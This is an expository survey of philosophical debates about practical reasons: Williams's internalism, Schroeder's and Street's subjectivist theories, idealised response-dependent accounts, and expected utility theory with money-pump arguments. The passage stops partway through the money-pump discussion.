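Williams's example is helped by the fact that most readers side with Owen. Someone who believes in external reasons can also think the Wingraves are wrong, simply because family pride isn't worth a military career. Williams also discusses a man who treats his wife badly and has no motive from which he could deliberate his way to being nicer. Brunero notes in *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons* that Williams has to say there is no reason for this husband to be nicer to her. Many people will find that much harder to believe than that there is no reason for Owen to join the army.

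### The classical reading and Finlay's

Most commentators take Williams to rely on the *Humean theory of motivation*, according to which beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. The argument on this classical reading is short:

1. A fact is a reason for someone to act only if it could motivate her to act.
2. It could motivate her only if she already has a desire that it engages.
3. So it is a reason for her only if she already has such a desire.

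Robertson (2019), in *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, defends the opening premise. A reason is supposed to favour a particular person's doing something, so she should be able to act on it. But many philosophers reject the Humean theory of motivation. What causes people to act is an empirical matter, and a belief might sometimes be enough on its own. Even if every action needs a desire, deliberation might produce one that does not derive from any earlier desire.

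The more serious problem is that "could" is ambiguous. If it means that the fact would motivate a fully rational person, almost everyone can accept the opening premise, but the Humean premise looks doubtful, because Nadia's indifference might itself be a failure of rationality. Korsgaard presses this Kantian point. If "could" means that the fact would motivate Nadia, as she now is, after good deliberation, the Humean premise is more plausible. But opponents then have no reason to accept the opening premise, since they think Nadia can have reasons that would not motivate her even then. No single meaning of "could" seems to make both premises plausible without assuming what Williams set out to prove.

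Finlay thinks that commentators have misread the paper. Williams rejected the simple desire model, granted that beliefs can motivate, and later said that he had no basic disagreement with Korsgaard on this matter. All this would be strange if he were relying on a Humean theory of motivation. On Finlay's reading, Williams starts from a claim about what the word "reason" means, which he adapted from the American philosopher Donald Davidson. To call a fact a reason for someone to act is to say that it *explains* why she would be motivated to act if she deliberated soundly. For instance, the fact that a glass contains gin is a reason for a man to drink from it, because it explains why he would want to do so if he were free of error and ignorance.

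Williams ties reasons to sound deliberation rather than complete virtue because anyone who deliberates already has an interest in getting the facts and the reasoning right, whereas not everyone has an interest in being good. Telling an amoral person what she would do if she cared about morality gives her no motive to do it.

Finlay also takes Williams to hold that a reason *for* Owen must be an explanation that Owen himself could reach by deliberating. To be an external reason, the family tradition would have to explain, independently of anything in his motivational set, why he would want to enlist. Nothing could do that, because every explanation of what a person does involves his psychology. Owen might come to believe that the tradition is a reason and be moved by that belief. But he could not cite this as evidence for the belief, since anything he took to be a reason could move him in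 the same way.

This version needs no Humean theory of motivation, because any disposition to respond to the tradition would make it a reason. Its weakest point, as Finlay agrees, is the claim about meaning. Perhaps a reason explains something else, such as why an act would be in some respect good. The fact that Nadia's brother is alone might explain why visiting him would be good, even if no amount of thought would make her want to go. Finlay's own view of reasons is similar, so he argues that Williams's argument is better than its reputation but does not defend it as sound.

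Julia Markovits offers a different argument for Williams's conclusion. She claims that what people have reason to believe depends mostly on what they already believe, and that their reasons for action depend in the same way on what they already want. Brunero replies with the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking the patient's allergies. Nothing the doctor believed suggested that the drug would do harm, but there was plenty of reason to believe it would, and she should have known. If evidence can give people reasons that their present beliefs don't, the comparison with belief gives little support to Williams's conclusion.

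### The angry squash player

Some philosophers object to any theory that ties people's reasons to what would motivate them under better conditions. Michael Smith borrows an example from Gary Watson. A man has just lost a game of squash and is so furious that he may smash his opponent in the face with his racquet if he crosses the court to shake hands. He has a reason to stay where he is. If he were fully rational, he would not be furious, so this danger would not motivate him to stay away. We therefore miss his reason if we consider only what would motivate him if he were fully rational. Philosophers call this mistake, in which the imagined conditions remove what gave the person his reason, the *conditional fallacy*.

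The example does not clearly count against Williams's view, which requires only sound deliberation. A man can be furious and still reason correctly that he is dangerous. Williams used a similar objection against John McDowell, who tied reasons to what would move a completely virtuous person. Williams argued that people with faults have reasons a completely virtuous person lacks, such as reasons to guard against those faults.

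Other cases do threaten Williams's view. Millgram describes Archie, who is so insensitive that he would upset the mourners at a funeral. That seems to be a reason for him to stay away, but he is too insensitive to see it, and if he could see it, he would no longer upset anyone. Schroeder describes Nate, who loves surprise parties but can't stand them when the surprise fails. That his friends are waiting in the living room is surely a reason for Nate to go in, but he can't act on it, because knowing about the party would spoil the surprise.

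Smith replies that the test should instead be what an improved version of the person would *want his actual self to do*, as if he were giving advice. This gives the right answers, since a calm squash player would want his angry self to stay put, and a fully informed Nate would want his ignorant self to walk into the living room. But M. S. Bedke asks why a more rational version of someone should have any desires about what the actual person does. Adopting this test also means giving up the idea on which Williams based his argument about Owen, that a person could act *for* any reason he has, because Nate can't act for his reason to walk into the living room, however good the advice.

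Finlay suggests that Williams would deny that these are genuine reasons. On this view, an unknown fact must bear closely on what someone is doing to give him a reason, and facts he could never take into account do not. This is more believable about Archie than about Nate, whose friends are just behind the door. Robertson thinks Williams's requirement can survive, and that the answer lies in how we distinguish reasons, since a person may know the same fact under different descriptions. Perhaps a friend could tell Nate only that he will enjoy what is in the living room. Nate could act on that, though it is not obvious that he would be acting on the same reason.

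### Blaming people who do not care

Williams accepts that blame implies a reason to act differently, so he has to explain why we blame people whose motives seem to give them none. He answers that blame can work as a "proleptic mechanism", treating a person as already having a reason and thereby helping to give her one. Suppose Nadia cares nothing for her brother but would hate to lose an old friend's respect. If the friend blames her for staying away, or clearly would, she has a reason to visit him. Tsai (2017), in *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame*, develops this idea that blame is effective because we want other people's respect.

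This seems true to much of ordinary life, and it explains why people who blame someone are often unclear whether they are pointing out a reason or trying to create one. But blame that comes as a surprise after the concert can't have given Nadia a reason to go to the hospital beforehand. The reason it creates is also the wrong one, at least at first, because the friend wants Nadia to go because her brother is alone, not to keep the friend's approval. And many philosophers think that people should get the blame they deserve, whether or not it will influence them.

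Bagley (2017), in *Properly Proleptic Blame*, raises a further puzzle about blame. If an offender could see her fault by reasoning soundly from her own values, she has made a mistake, and hostility seems unnecessary. If she could not, it seems futile to demand that she see it. Bagley's solution builds on Williams's remarks about vagueness. A person's values may not settle which of several conclusions she would reach by sound reasoning, and blame presses her toward one of them.

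Bagley's example comes from E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*. Henry Wilcox once had a mistress, but he refuses to let his wife Margaret's sister spend a night in the family's old cottage because the sister has taken a lover. Margaret furiously demands that he see the connection. He accuses her of blackmail, and she lets go of his hands. When she next sees him, she is no longer angry and tells him she is leaving. On Bagley's account, her anger made sense only while Henry might still have come to see what he had done.

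Neither account covers a person whose values clearly leave no room for the concern we demand of her and who does not want our respect, yet we blame such people. Brunero imagines a doctor who knows that a drug will cause an allergic reaction, doesn't care, and prescribes it anyway. Nobody thinks her indifference excuses her. Williams could say that we are only condemning her as callous, and Gardner, in *Why Blame?*, thinks that some blame can survive even if there are no external reasons. But if so, blame does not always imply that the person had a reason to act differently, and Williams did not need the proleptic mechanism to defend blaming people who do not care.

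## Schroeder and Street: how a desire or a value makes a fact a reason

Williams's view sets a condition on having a reason, but it does not explain how a person's motives could make a fact a reason for her. Mark Schroeder and Sharon Street, two American philosophers, have given the most detailed answers, and both defend the source claim. Schroeder thinks a fact becomes a reason through its connection with a desire, while Street thinks the connection must be with something the person values. Schroeder also hopes to show that everyone has moral reasons, whatever they want, but Street accepts that someone with strange enough values would have none.

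### Why start with dancing?

In Schroeder's example, Ronnie loves to dance and Bradley can't stand it, so the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away. Schroeder, in *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, thinks almost everyone can agree that something in their psychologies explains the difference, whether it is what they want, enjoy, care about or value. He chooses desire, but the threat to morality is much the same whichever attitude we choose, because none of them seems certain to be present in everyone.

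Schroeder builds his theory of all reasons on Ronnie's case because he thinks we learn what makes something a reason by comparing people who have it with people who don't. Katie's case may seem a better place to start, since her need for help seems to be a reason for anyone to help her, and a more important one than Ronnie's. But if everyone has that reason, we can't make the comparison. Similarly, if Eve is everybody's ancestor, studying her descendants won't teach us what ancestry is, because there is nobody to compare them with. Japheth, the ancestor of some people but not others, is much more useful. A theory of reasons still has to be right about Katie, just as an account of ancestry has to be right about Eve.

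Promises also give different people different reasons. Al has promised to meet Rose at the diner at noon, and Andy has promised to visit his mother in hospital then, so they have reasons to go to different places. But they share a more basic reason to keep their promises, since breaking one is a breach of trust. If everyone also had a basic reason to do what they want, Ronnie's desire would be just a circumstance to which that shared reason applies, like Al's promise, and reasons would not ultimately come from desires.

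Schroeder asks what this universal reason could be. Brett wants to finish a doctorate in philosophy and also to become a rock star. The fact that his dissertation will get him the degree is a reason to work on it, and the fact that he needs an album to get a record deal is a reason to record one. No single fact seems to favour both, let alone everything anybody might want to do. Schroeder concludes that the desire explains the reason more directly, because having a reason consists partly in having a suitable desire. In the same way, having three straight sides explains why the Bermuda Triangle is a triangle, because that is what being a triangle consists in.

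An opponent might suggest that everyone has a reason to do what they will enjoy. This explains Ronnie's reason, but people also want things they don't expect to enjoy. The opponent could then say that such desires give reasons only when the thing wanted is worth having, which is close to the objective view. So the argument gives Humeans a good reason to start with Ronnie, but it doesn't show that all reasons must resemble his. Schroeder claims only a presumption in the theory's favour.

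### The definition, and Ronnie on the dance floor

In his book *Slaves of the Passions*, Schroeder calls his theory *Hypotheticalism*. On its definition, a fact R is a reason for a person X to do A if, and only if, X desires some outcome p, and R is part of what explains why X's doing A would promote p. An action promotes an outcome if it makes the outcome more likely than doing nothing would:

P(p, if X does A) > P(p, if X does nothing)

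In Ronnie's case, R is the fact that there will be dancing, A is going to the party, and p is that he dances. That fact explains why going makes him more likely to dance. Bradley has no desire that the dancing would help to satisfy, so the fact that there will be dancing is not a reason for him to go.

Ronnie's desire is a background condition and not part of the reason R. *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons* (Schroeder 2007) compares reasons with presidents. A person must meet certain conditions to be president of the United States, but those conditions are not parts of the president. Keeping desires out of reasons allows several people to have literally the same reason. If each person's reason included her own desire, Katie's need could not by itself be a reason for everyone.

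A review of *Slaves of the Passions* questions whether the distinction goes very deep. Joe heads for a café called the Mill because there is coffee there, without thinking about his liking for coffee. Reminding himself that he likes it would waste a moment, but he would still be deliberating well. Perhaps we leave our desires out only because they are obvious, just as we usually explain a fire by mentioning the spark and not the oxygen, though both were necessary. The reviewer is probably right that our habits of thought are weak evidence of which facts belong to the reason itself. But Schroeder's distinction could still hold, and he needs it for his account of morality.

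Bedke (2008), in *A New Theory of Humean Reasons?*, raises a different problem. Ronnie has a reason to put on his shoes, leave the house and find the dance floor, since each makes it more likely that he will dance. It is harder to find a reason for him to dance once he is on the floor, because the definition requires a fact that explains why his dancing promotes his dancing. If he cares about almost nothing else, the only candidate seems to be that by dancing he dances, and nobody would give that as a reason. Similarly, if you want to rescue your wife from a lake, your reason to do so would be that by rescuing her you rescue her.

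Ronnie might say instead that the band is good or that his friends are dancing. On Schroeder's definition, these facts are reasons only if they connect with some desire, such as a desire to dance with friends, and we can then ask what reason he has to dance with them. Bedke thinks that older Humean theories do better here, because on them Ronnie's reason can be that he wants to dance or would enjoy it. The objection counts against Schroeder's explanation of how reasons depend on desires, though it doesn't refute the idea that they do, since on a Humean theory a person's reasons ought to be clearest when she is doing what she wants for its own sake.

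### Too many reasons and too few

Aunt Margaret wants to recreate a Martha Stewart catalogue scene on Mars, and nobody will give her a spacecraft. On Schroeder's definition, she therefore has a reason to start building one in her backyard. Cousin Lucille, who wants to be a successful axe-murderer, likewise has a reason to practise her swing. Frankfurt used a similar case, a sudden desire to shoot his son, to argue that some desires give no reason at all.

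Schroeder accepts that Margaret and Lucille have these reasons, and tries to explain why we find this hard to believe. When someone tells us there is a reason to do something, we assume the reason is worth considering, especially if she doesn't say what it is. His example is the claim that you have a reason to eat your car, which sounds false. It sounds slightly less mad when he adds that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron, and is easier still to accept when he says that this is about as poor as reasons get and that you shouldn't even be wondering whether to eat your car. This suggests that we were rejecting the implication that the reason was a good one.

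The explanation works well for the car and fairly well for Margaret. It is less convincing for Lucille, because many people will feel that her wish to kill carries no weight, rather than very little.

Katie's case raises the opposite problem, because some people seem to have no desire that helping her would serve. Schroeder thinks many different desires can support the same reason, so he does not look for one desire that everybody shares. Susan wants coffee and also wants to talk about a new idea with other philosophers, who tend to gather where there is coffee. Each desire makes the fact that there is coffee in the lounge a reason for her to go there, so she would still have that reason if she lost either one. If *every* possible desire supported a certain reason, anyone who wanted anything would have that reason, and nobody could lose it by losing any particular desire.

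This suggestion works only if an action can promote a desire very easily, and Schroeder argues that it can. Suppose you want to be home by six and can take one of three roads. The first will get you there in time but is ugly. The second is pretty but will certainly make you late, and the third is just as pretty and gives you an even chance of being on time. Your wish to be home by six gives you some reason to take the third road, because it has an advantage over the second. It would still have an advantage if the chance were only one per cent.

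*Humean agent-neutral reasons?* (Evers 2009) quotes a passage from Schroeder's book that applies this to belief. Mary wants new shoes. A mistake about any subject might lead to other mistakes, and eventually to one that makes it harder for her to get the shoes. So her desire for shoes gives her a reason, for any proposition, to believe it only if it is true. Doing the right thing might likewise contribute slightly to satisfying any desire.

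The example of indifferent Nadia assumed that visiting her brother would serve nothing she cares about. If Schroeder is right, that assumption may be wrong, because if she wants anything, the fact that her brother is alone may help explain why a visit would make what she wants very slightly more likely.

Evers objects that it isn't clear what "doing nothing" means. If it means sitting still, nobody can have a reason to sit still, because sitting still can't make anything more likely than sitting still does. If it means carrying on with what one was doing, the same argument implies that nobody can have a reason to carry on. And whatever the comparison is, a true belief about some abstract question in metaphysics may not improve Mary's chances of getting shoes. Similarly, helping Katie has little bearing on most of what people want.

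McPherson, in *Mark Schroeder's Hypotheticalism*, worries instead that there will be far too many reasons of this kind. Suppose your keys are in the kitchen and you wrongly believe that Amy has them. You are more likely to find them if you also wrongly believe that Amy is in the kitchen. False beliefs can therefore promote desires just as true ones can. Even scratching your ear, or trying to drive off a cliff, has some remote chance of getting you home on time. If such a slight connection gives everyone a reason to help Katie, it seems likely to give everyone a reason to harm her too.

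This is the more serious objection. Schroeder needs a connection that holds between almost any desire and helping Katie, but not between almost any desire and harming her. The idea of making an outcome more likely doesn't favour kindness over cruelty. He could say that there are reasons to harm Katie but that they have hardly any weight, though this reply would depend heavily on his account of weight.

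### How much a reason weighs

Humeans have usually accepted what Schroeder calls *Proportionalism*, the claim that a reason weighs more the stronger the desire behind it and the better the action promotes that desire. This seems right about Ronnie, who has a better reason to go to the party the more he wants to dance. But if Lucille wants to be an axe-murderer more than anything else, Proportionalism implies that she has a weighty reason to practise. It also implies that the reason to help Katie will usually be negligible if it depends on minute effects on other people's desires.

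Schroeder therefore rejects Proportionalism. He says that a reason is weighty when it is correct to place a lot of weight on it, and that further reasons determine how much weight is correct. In his example, you see Tom Grabit leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt and cackle, which is a good reason to believe that Tom stole it. The reason is worse if Tom has an identical twin, Tim. If their mother says that Tim is in Bangkok, you should worry less about the twin, unless she is a notorious liar. These considerations eventually run out, and their combined effect determines how good your original reason was.

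Schroeder has to explain why personal dislikes can't reduce the weight of moral reasons. Ryan can't stand Katie, but in passages that Evers quotes, Schroeder says this is the wrong kind of reason for Ryan to give her need less weight. For any activity, the right kind of reasons are those people have because they are engaged in it, as chess players have reasons to follow the rules of chess. Every agent decides what to do, and placing weight on reasons is part of deciding. So only reasons that every agent shares can affect how much a reason weighs.

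Evers finds this incredible. Suppose you like both chocolate and vanilla ice cream, had chocolate yesterday and enjoy some variety. That seems an excellent reason to give more weight to your liking for vanilla today, though not every agent shares it. Schroeder's account of weight also relies on everyone having the right reasons, which McPherson's objection puts in doubt. If everyone has some reason to do nearly anything, it is hard to see how shared reasons could show that helping Katie matters more than harming her.

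The reviewer of *Slaves of the Passions* argues that Schroeder can't fully escape Proportionalism. Suppose you already have a 50 per cent chance of getting what you want. You have a reason to do something that would raise it to 51 per cent, because that promotes your desire, but not to do something that would lower it to 49 per cent. Some reason outweighs none, so you have more reason to do the more effective action. The same argument works for any two actions that differ in effectiveness, as long as your existing chance lies between the chances they would give you. It would be strange if you could have more reason to do the less effective action merely because your existing chance was different.

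This is persuasive about the effectiveness of actions but less so about the strength of desires. The reviewer also complains that on Schroeder's theory our desires offer "little or no guidance", since they give us some reason to do almost anything and don't determine how much each reason weighs. For someone drawn to the Humean theory because it respects what people care about, that guidance may be too much to give up in order to accommodate morality.

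Evers points out that even a successful version would make a person's reason to stop torturing a cat depend on how stopping would affect his own desires. Many people would object because they think his desires are irrelevant to whether he has that reason.

### Street: what follows from a person's values

Street's theory is a form of *constructivism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes constructivist views as holding that normative truths are not fixed by facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under some specified conditions of choice. Street applies the idea to one person at a time, so what Nadia has reason to do depends on what her own values commit her to, whether or not anyone else agrees.

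Street uses "valuing" to mean taking things to be good or bad, required or optional, or reasons for doing something. A person can value something in this sense without putting it into words. Valuing carries commitments that desiring lacks. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), a philosophy blog, explains the difference with a man whose diseased leg will threaten his life unless surgeons amputate it. He can want both to live and to keep his leg without being confused. But if he claimed to value his life, understood that he would die without the operation, and sincerely said that he saw no reason at all to have it, we would doubt that he valued his life. For Street, part of valuing an end is taking oneself to have reason to do what one sees is necessary for it.

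She hopes in this way to explain truths about reasons without assuming that anything in particular is worth valuing. Let V be everything that a person values, and F the non-normative facts, which include facts about hospitals and trams but nothing about what is good or what anyone ought to do. Then:

R is a reason for X to do A if and only if the judgement that R counts in favour of doing A follows from V and F.

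Suppose Nadia values her brother's recovery but thinks visits only tire patients. In fact he is alone, company would help him recover, and the last tram to the hospital leaves at seven. It follows from her values and these facts that his being alone is a reason for her to visit, and that the time of the last tram is a reason to leave work early. Nadia believes she has no reason to go, but she is wrong by the standard of her own values. If she valued neither his recovery nor anything else a visit would serve, the same facts would give her no reason to go.

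Her values can also be mistaken, but only by the standard of her other values. Some constructivists take a few values for granted and work out what follows from them. Street takes none for granted, so Nadia may revise any of her values in light of the rest.

Street's theory differs most clearly from Schroeder's in the case of Aunt Margaret. For Street, a mere urge to recreate the catalogue scene on Mars need not give her any reason to build her spacecraft. But if she values the project and it fits with everything else she values, she may have a very good reason to build it. Street's theory therefore gives less weight than Schroeder's to passing desires, and more to a strange ambition that someone has thought through.

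### Whose point of view, and which rules?

It isn't entirely clear what "follows" means in Street's theory. From her own point of view, Nadia is deciding what to do, and her conclusion might simply be to visit him. "Nadia has a reason to visit" is a statement *about* Nadia that her doctor could make, and it isn't obvious how that could follow from her values, which may concern only her brother. It doesn't seem to follow from the point of view of agents in general either, since being an agent doesn't require valuing anyone's recovery.

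The natural fix is to treat these as two levels. The statement about Nadia is true when the practical conclusion follows within her point of view, and the definition above already has this form. But the doctor can now accept that Nadia has a reason without thinking that anything counts in favor of a visit, because the statement only reports what Nadia's values commit her to. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (2025) argues that Street's position is a kind of relativism. Street can accept this label, since she already holds that people with different values can have different reasons.

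The *Critique* also argues that the theory needs substantive normative assumptions of its own. It may need them when values conflict. Suppose Nadia values loyalty to her family but also thinks that people who have hurt her deserve nothing from her. Her brother once hurt her badly. If neither principle allows exceptions, she has to revise one, and consistency doesn't determine which. A rule that she should keep the value that fits best with her others, or the one she feels more deeply, might settle the conflict. But any such rule is itself a claim about how a person ought to decide, and Nadia might reject it.

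Street could answer that there is no fact about what Nadia has reason to do until she settles the conflict. This avoids the extra assumption and seems true to how some conflicts feel. But it also leaves fewer questions that Nadia could get wrong, which fits the *Critique*'s further complaint that the theory leaves less room for mistakes than it seems to.

### The perfectly coherent Caligula

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who aims above all to make other people suffer. All his values fit together perfectly, and he knows all the non-normative facts. His values don't imply that he has a reason to stop torturing people, so on Street's theory he has none. Street accepts this conclusion. She also defends the possibility of other coherent eccentrics, including Derek Parfit's imaginary man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays.

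Street tries to make her conclusion less shocking by pointing out how unlike us this Caligula would have to be. Real tyrants want affection and admiration, deceive themselves, and have moments of pity or shame, so their cruelty usually conflicts with something else they value. When we feel sure that Caligula has a reason to stop, we may be thinking of a real tyrant. The rest of us would still have every reason to lock up a Caligula who had no reason to stop.

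This warning about imagining strange minds is fair, but if we can't trust our intuitions about such a creature, we can't use him as evidence *for* Street's theory either. Ordinary indifference is also a more troubling case than perfect cruelty. The husband who treats his wife badly in Williams's example need not be a monster, and nothing he values may give him a reason to be nicer to her. Street would have to look at his particular values, and she can't guarantee that they give him such a reason.

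In 2016 Street qualified her view, arguing that one conclusion about practical reasons does follow from every possible point of view. It concerns how to live with the eventual loss of everything one loves.

### The evolutionary argument

Street denies that Caligula has missed any further fact, and she supports this with an argument against *normative realism*. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a Harvard seminar, gives her definition of this as the view that some normative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Her opening premise is that natural selection and other evolutionary factors have greatly influenced what we value. We care about our own survival and our children's, for instance, and ancestors who cared about these things left more descendants. From there she argues as follows:

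1. Either the evolutionary influences on our values had something to do with independent truths about value, or they did not.
2. If they did not, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values matched those truths, so we should think that many of them are probably wrong.
3. If they did, the likely explanation is that grasping these truths helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce.
4. But this is a poor scientific explanation. Caring for their children helped people to leave descendants whether or not it was independently good.
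5. So realists must accept either scepticism about their values or bad science.

Street's own theory is supposed to avoid the coincidence. If truths about reasons depend on what we value, then evolution shaped those truths by shaping our values.

Realists sometimes reply that survival really is good, so when evolution made us value it, it pushed us towards the truth. Street objects that this reply relies on the values in question. In *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, Berker (2014) argues that evolution tells us very little about what ultimately grounds reasons and values. In Berker's view, the hard part of Street's argument is an old problem about how to justify our most basic ways of forming beliefs without relying on them. The same problem arises for perception and memory, and giving up realism doesn't solve it.

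The argument can also be used against Street's own theory. Her claim that reasons depend on a person's values is itself a claim about reasons, and it conflicts with many people's attitudes. If it is true anyway, something other than those attitudes seems to make it true. Evolution also shaped the intuitions that make the claim attractive, like all our others. And evolution did not select people for skill at working out what follows from their values. Nadia's immediate sense of what she has reason to do might conflict sharply with the rest of what she values, even though both have an evolutionary history.

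Street has a good answer to the worry about Nadia. People can check their judgements against one another, and on her theory this brings them closer to the truth, because the truth consists in what would survive such checking. Realists have no similar guarantee. But the answer assumes Street's theory, so it can't also be the reason for accepting that theory. The evolutionary argument counts against realism without giving much independent support to Street's view.

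### Actual or idealised attitudes

Schroeder and Street both begin with the attitudes people actually have, though Street tests them against one another. Other philosophers say that our reasons depend on the attitudes we *would* have if we were better informed or more rational. Marko Jurjako, of the University of Rijeka in Croatia, takes this approach in a 2024 book, which was the subject of a 2026 symposium in the journal *Prolegomena*.

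In *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako aims to explain reasons in a way that fits a scientific understanding of the natural and social world. In *Précis of the Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) argues that within this framework reasons for action can't be wholly independent of minds, because they arise from evolved capacities that regulate our behaviour. On this view, a person's reasons for action depend on the responses of an idealised agent, so the theory can count some of the person's actual desires as mistaken.

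Milevski (2026), in *Naturalism and Normativity*, objects that usefulness in evolution doesn't settle what we ought to do. Even if a disposition to favour one's relatives helped our ancestors, we can still sensibly ask whether it gives us a reason. Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, asks for a fuller explanation of why we should accept theories that make reasons depend on anyone's responses. Jurjako also uses Street's evolutionary argument, and Tanyi (2026), in *Naturalism, Normativity, and Reasons*, criticises that use. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, replies to these critics and defends the claim that naturalism favours subjectivist theories. Naturalism counts against mysterious facts about value, but it leaves open whether reasons depend on people's actual attitudes or on improved ones.

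Tanyi also criticises Jurjako's response to a challenge from the philosopher David Enoch. We check a coat's colour in daylight because daylight helps us see what colour it is. If there were reasons independent of our attitudes, being calm and well informed might similarly help us see them. But subjectivists deny that such reasons exist, so Enoch asks why they should trust an idealised person's attitudes more than an actual person's. If they do so only to avoid embarrassing examples, the idealisation looks arbitrary.

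Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, argues that a simpler form of subjectivism can solve the puzzle that leads Jurjako to idealise. In Williams's petrol example, the man's actual desire for gin gives him no reason, on Schroeder's definition, to drink the petrol, so we don't need to ask what he would want if he were better informed.

Idealisation matters more when the question is what to want for its own sake. Suppose Nadia would want to visit her brother only after picturing him on the ward. A subjectivist who idealises can agree with Williams that she already has a reason to go. One who doesn't may have to say that she would acquire a reason only if she pictured it. Many people will prefer the first answer. But Enoch's challenge is hardest to meet here, because we need to explain why Nadia's desires after picturing the ward are a better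 guide than her desires before. The obvious explanation is that she now appreciates how bad it is for him to be alone. A subjectivist can't rely on that explanation, because it implies that the badness of his situation was there for her to appreciate before she cared about it.

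## Formal accounts: rationality as consistent preference

A formal account of rationality avoids this problem because it doesn't require us to decide which of Nadia's desires are the better guide. It requires only that her preferences at any one time be consistent. If she prefers the concert before she pictures the ward and prefers the hospital afterwards, she may be rational both times.

This is a theory of rationality and leaves open which facts are reasons. But it appeals most to Humeans, who doubt that a person's final ends can be judged one at a time and still want to say that she can go wrong.

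### Why leave ends out?

A Humean can criticise a desire without appealing to anything outside the person. In an example from Wallace and Kiesewetter, someone's desire for leisure interferes with her professional success, which matters more to her. She therefore has grounds for giving up some leisure, whether or not success is really worth more. Many philosophers extend this idea to all of a person's ends, so that the rational action is the one that best serves the whole set, given her beliefs about the likely results.

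One option can serve an agent's ends best only if those ends are in some order. Morris and Ripstein explain in *Practical Reason and Preference* that a complete ranking makes all the alternatives comparable, and that a transitive one ensures that some alternative ranks highest. These requirements come from the idea of acting effectively, so people with very different ends, such as a nun and a gambler, can accept them. A charge of irrationality is also hard to dismiss when it rests on a conflict among one's own preferences. By contrast, an objectivist who tells indifferent Nadia that she has overlooked a reason must first convince her that the reason exists.

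The account doesn't assume that people are selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls the idea that it does a common misconception, which economists' models have encouraged. Nadia may prefer outcomes in which her brother has company, or in which she has not lied to him, and these preferences count in the same way as her preference for loud music.

### The axioms and the theorem

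In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated conditions under which numbers can represent a person's preferences, including her preferences between gambles. Write X ≽ Y if she likes X at least as much as Y, and X ~ Y if she is indifferent between them. Write pX + (1 − p)Z for a lottery that gives X with probability p and otherwise gives Z. There are four conditions, or axioms:

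1. *Completeness.* She can compare any two options: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
2. *Transitivity.* If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
3. *Continuity.* If X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then for some probability p she is indifferent between Y and a gamble on the other two: pX + (1 − p)Z ~ Y.
4. *Independence.* Mixing the same third option into both sides changes nothing. For any p above zero, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z.

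Independence is the least familiar of these. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a tram strike will keep Nadia at home whatever she decides. The strike would have the same result either way, so it should not affect whether she prefers to set out for the hospital or the concert.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a *utility function* u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

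EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M)

The zero point and unit of u are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If u represents her preferences, so does a·u + b, for any positive a and any b. The theorem doesn't imply that she calculates, or that utility is something she is trying to get.

Suppose now that Nadia does care about her brother, but that he sleeps through much of the day. If she goes to the hospital she will miss the concert, and if he is asleep she will have missed both. She would most like to find him awake, and she would rather hear the concert than miss both. Give the best of these outcomes a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. To find the number for the concert, we ask how likely he must be to be awake for her to be indifferent between the concert for certain and taking her chances at the ward. If her answer is 0.7, then:

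u(concert) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

A nurse tells her there is a 0.8 chance he will be awake. The hospital then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which is more than the concert's 0.7, so she should go to the hospital. On a scale from 1 to 5, the concert would score 3.8 and the hospital 4.2, so the advice would be the same.

Her cousin Viktor has the opposite preferences. His utilities are 1 for missing both, 0.3 for the concert and 0 for finding her brother awake. Given the nurse's estimate, going to the hospital has an expected utility of 0.2 for him, so he should go to the concert. If Nadia's preferences satisfy the axioms, so do Viktor's, because reversing every preference in a consistent set produces another consistent set. Gibbard's Caligula and Hume's man who would rather see the world destroyed than scratch his finger can also satisfy the axioms.

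The 0.7 comes from Nadia's willingness to gamble, so it may partly reflect a dislike of risk, and not only how much she cares about music compared with her brother. We also can't compare it with anyone else's number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people might have exactly the same utilities even though the best outcome is a dream come true for one and merely the best of a bad lot for the other.

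In most decisions, no one tells us the probabilities. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if a person's preferences satisfy a longer list of axioms, those preferences determine both her utilities and how likely she thinks each possibility is.

Continuity is not quite neutral about ends. Suppose no probability of her brother's death is small enough for Nadia to accept it for the sake of a concert. She then violates the axiom. Its defenders reply that people who say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note. This is a good reason to doubt that many people have such absolute priorities, but it does not show that someone who had them, and so refused to cross the street for ten dollars, would be irrational.

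### Money pumps

The usual defence of transitivity is that anyone who violates it can lose money for nothing. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 with an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She would prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000 for the much better pay. She would prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it brings more prestige for only slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. A corrupt dean charges her $20 for each swap. After three swaps she has her original offer back and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the process.

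If she knows what the dean is planning, though, she can stop him. She can see that after the second swap she would pay for the third and be back where she started, but poorer. So she makes the first swap, refuses the second and keeps the assistant professorship.

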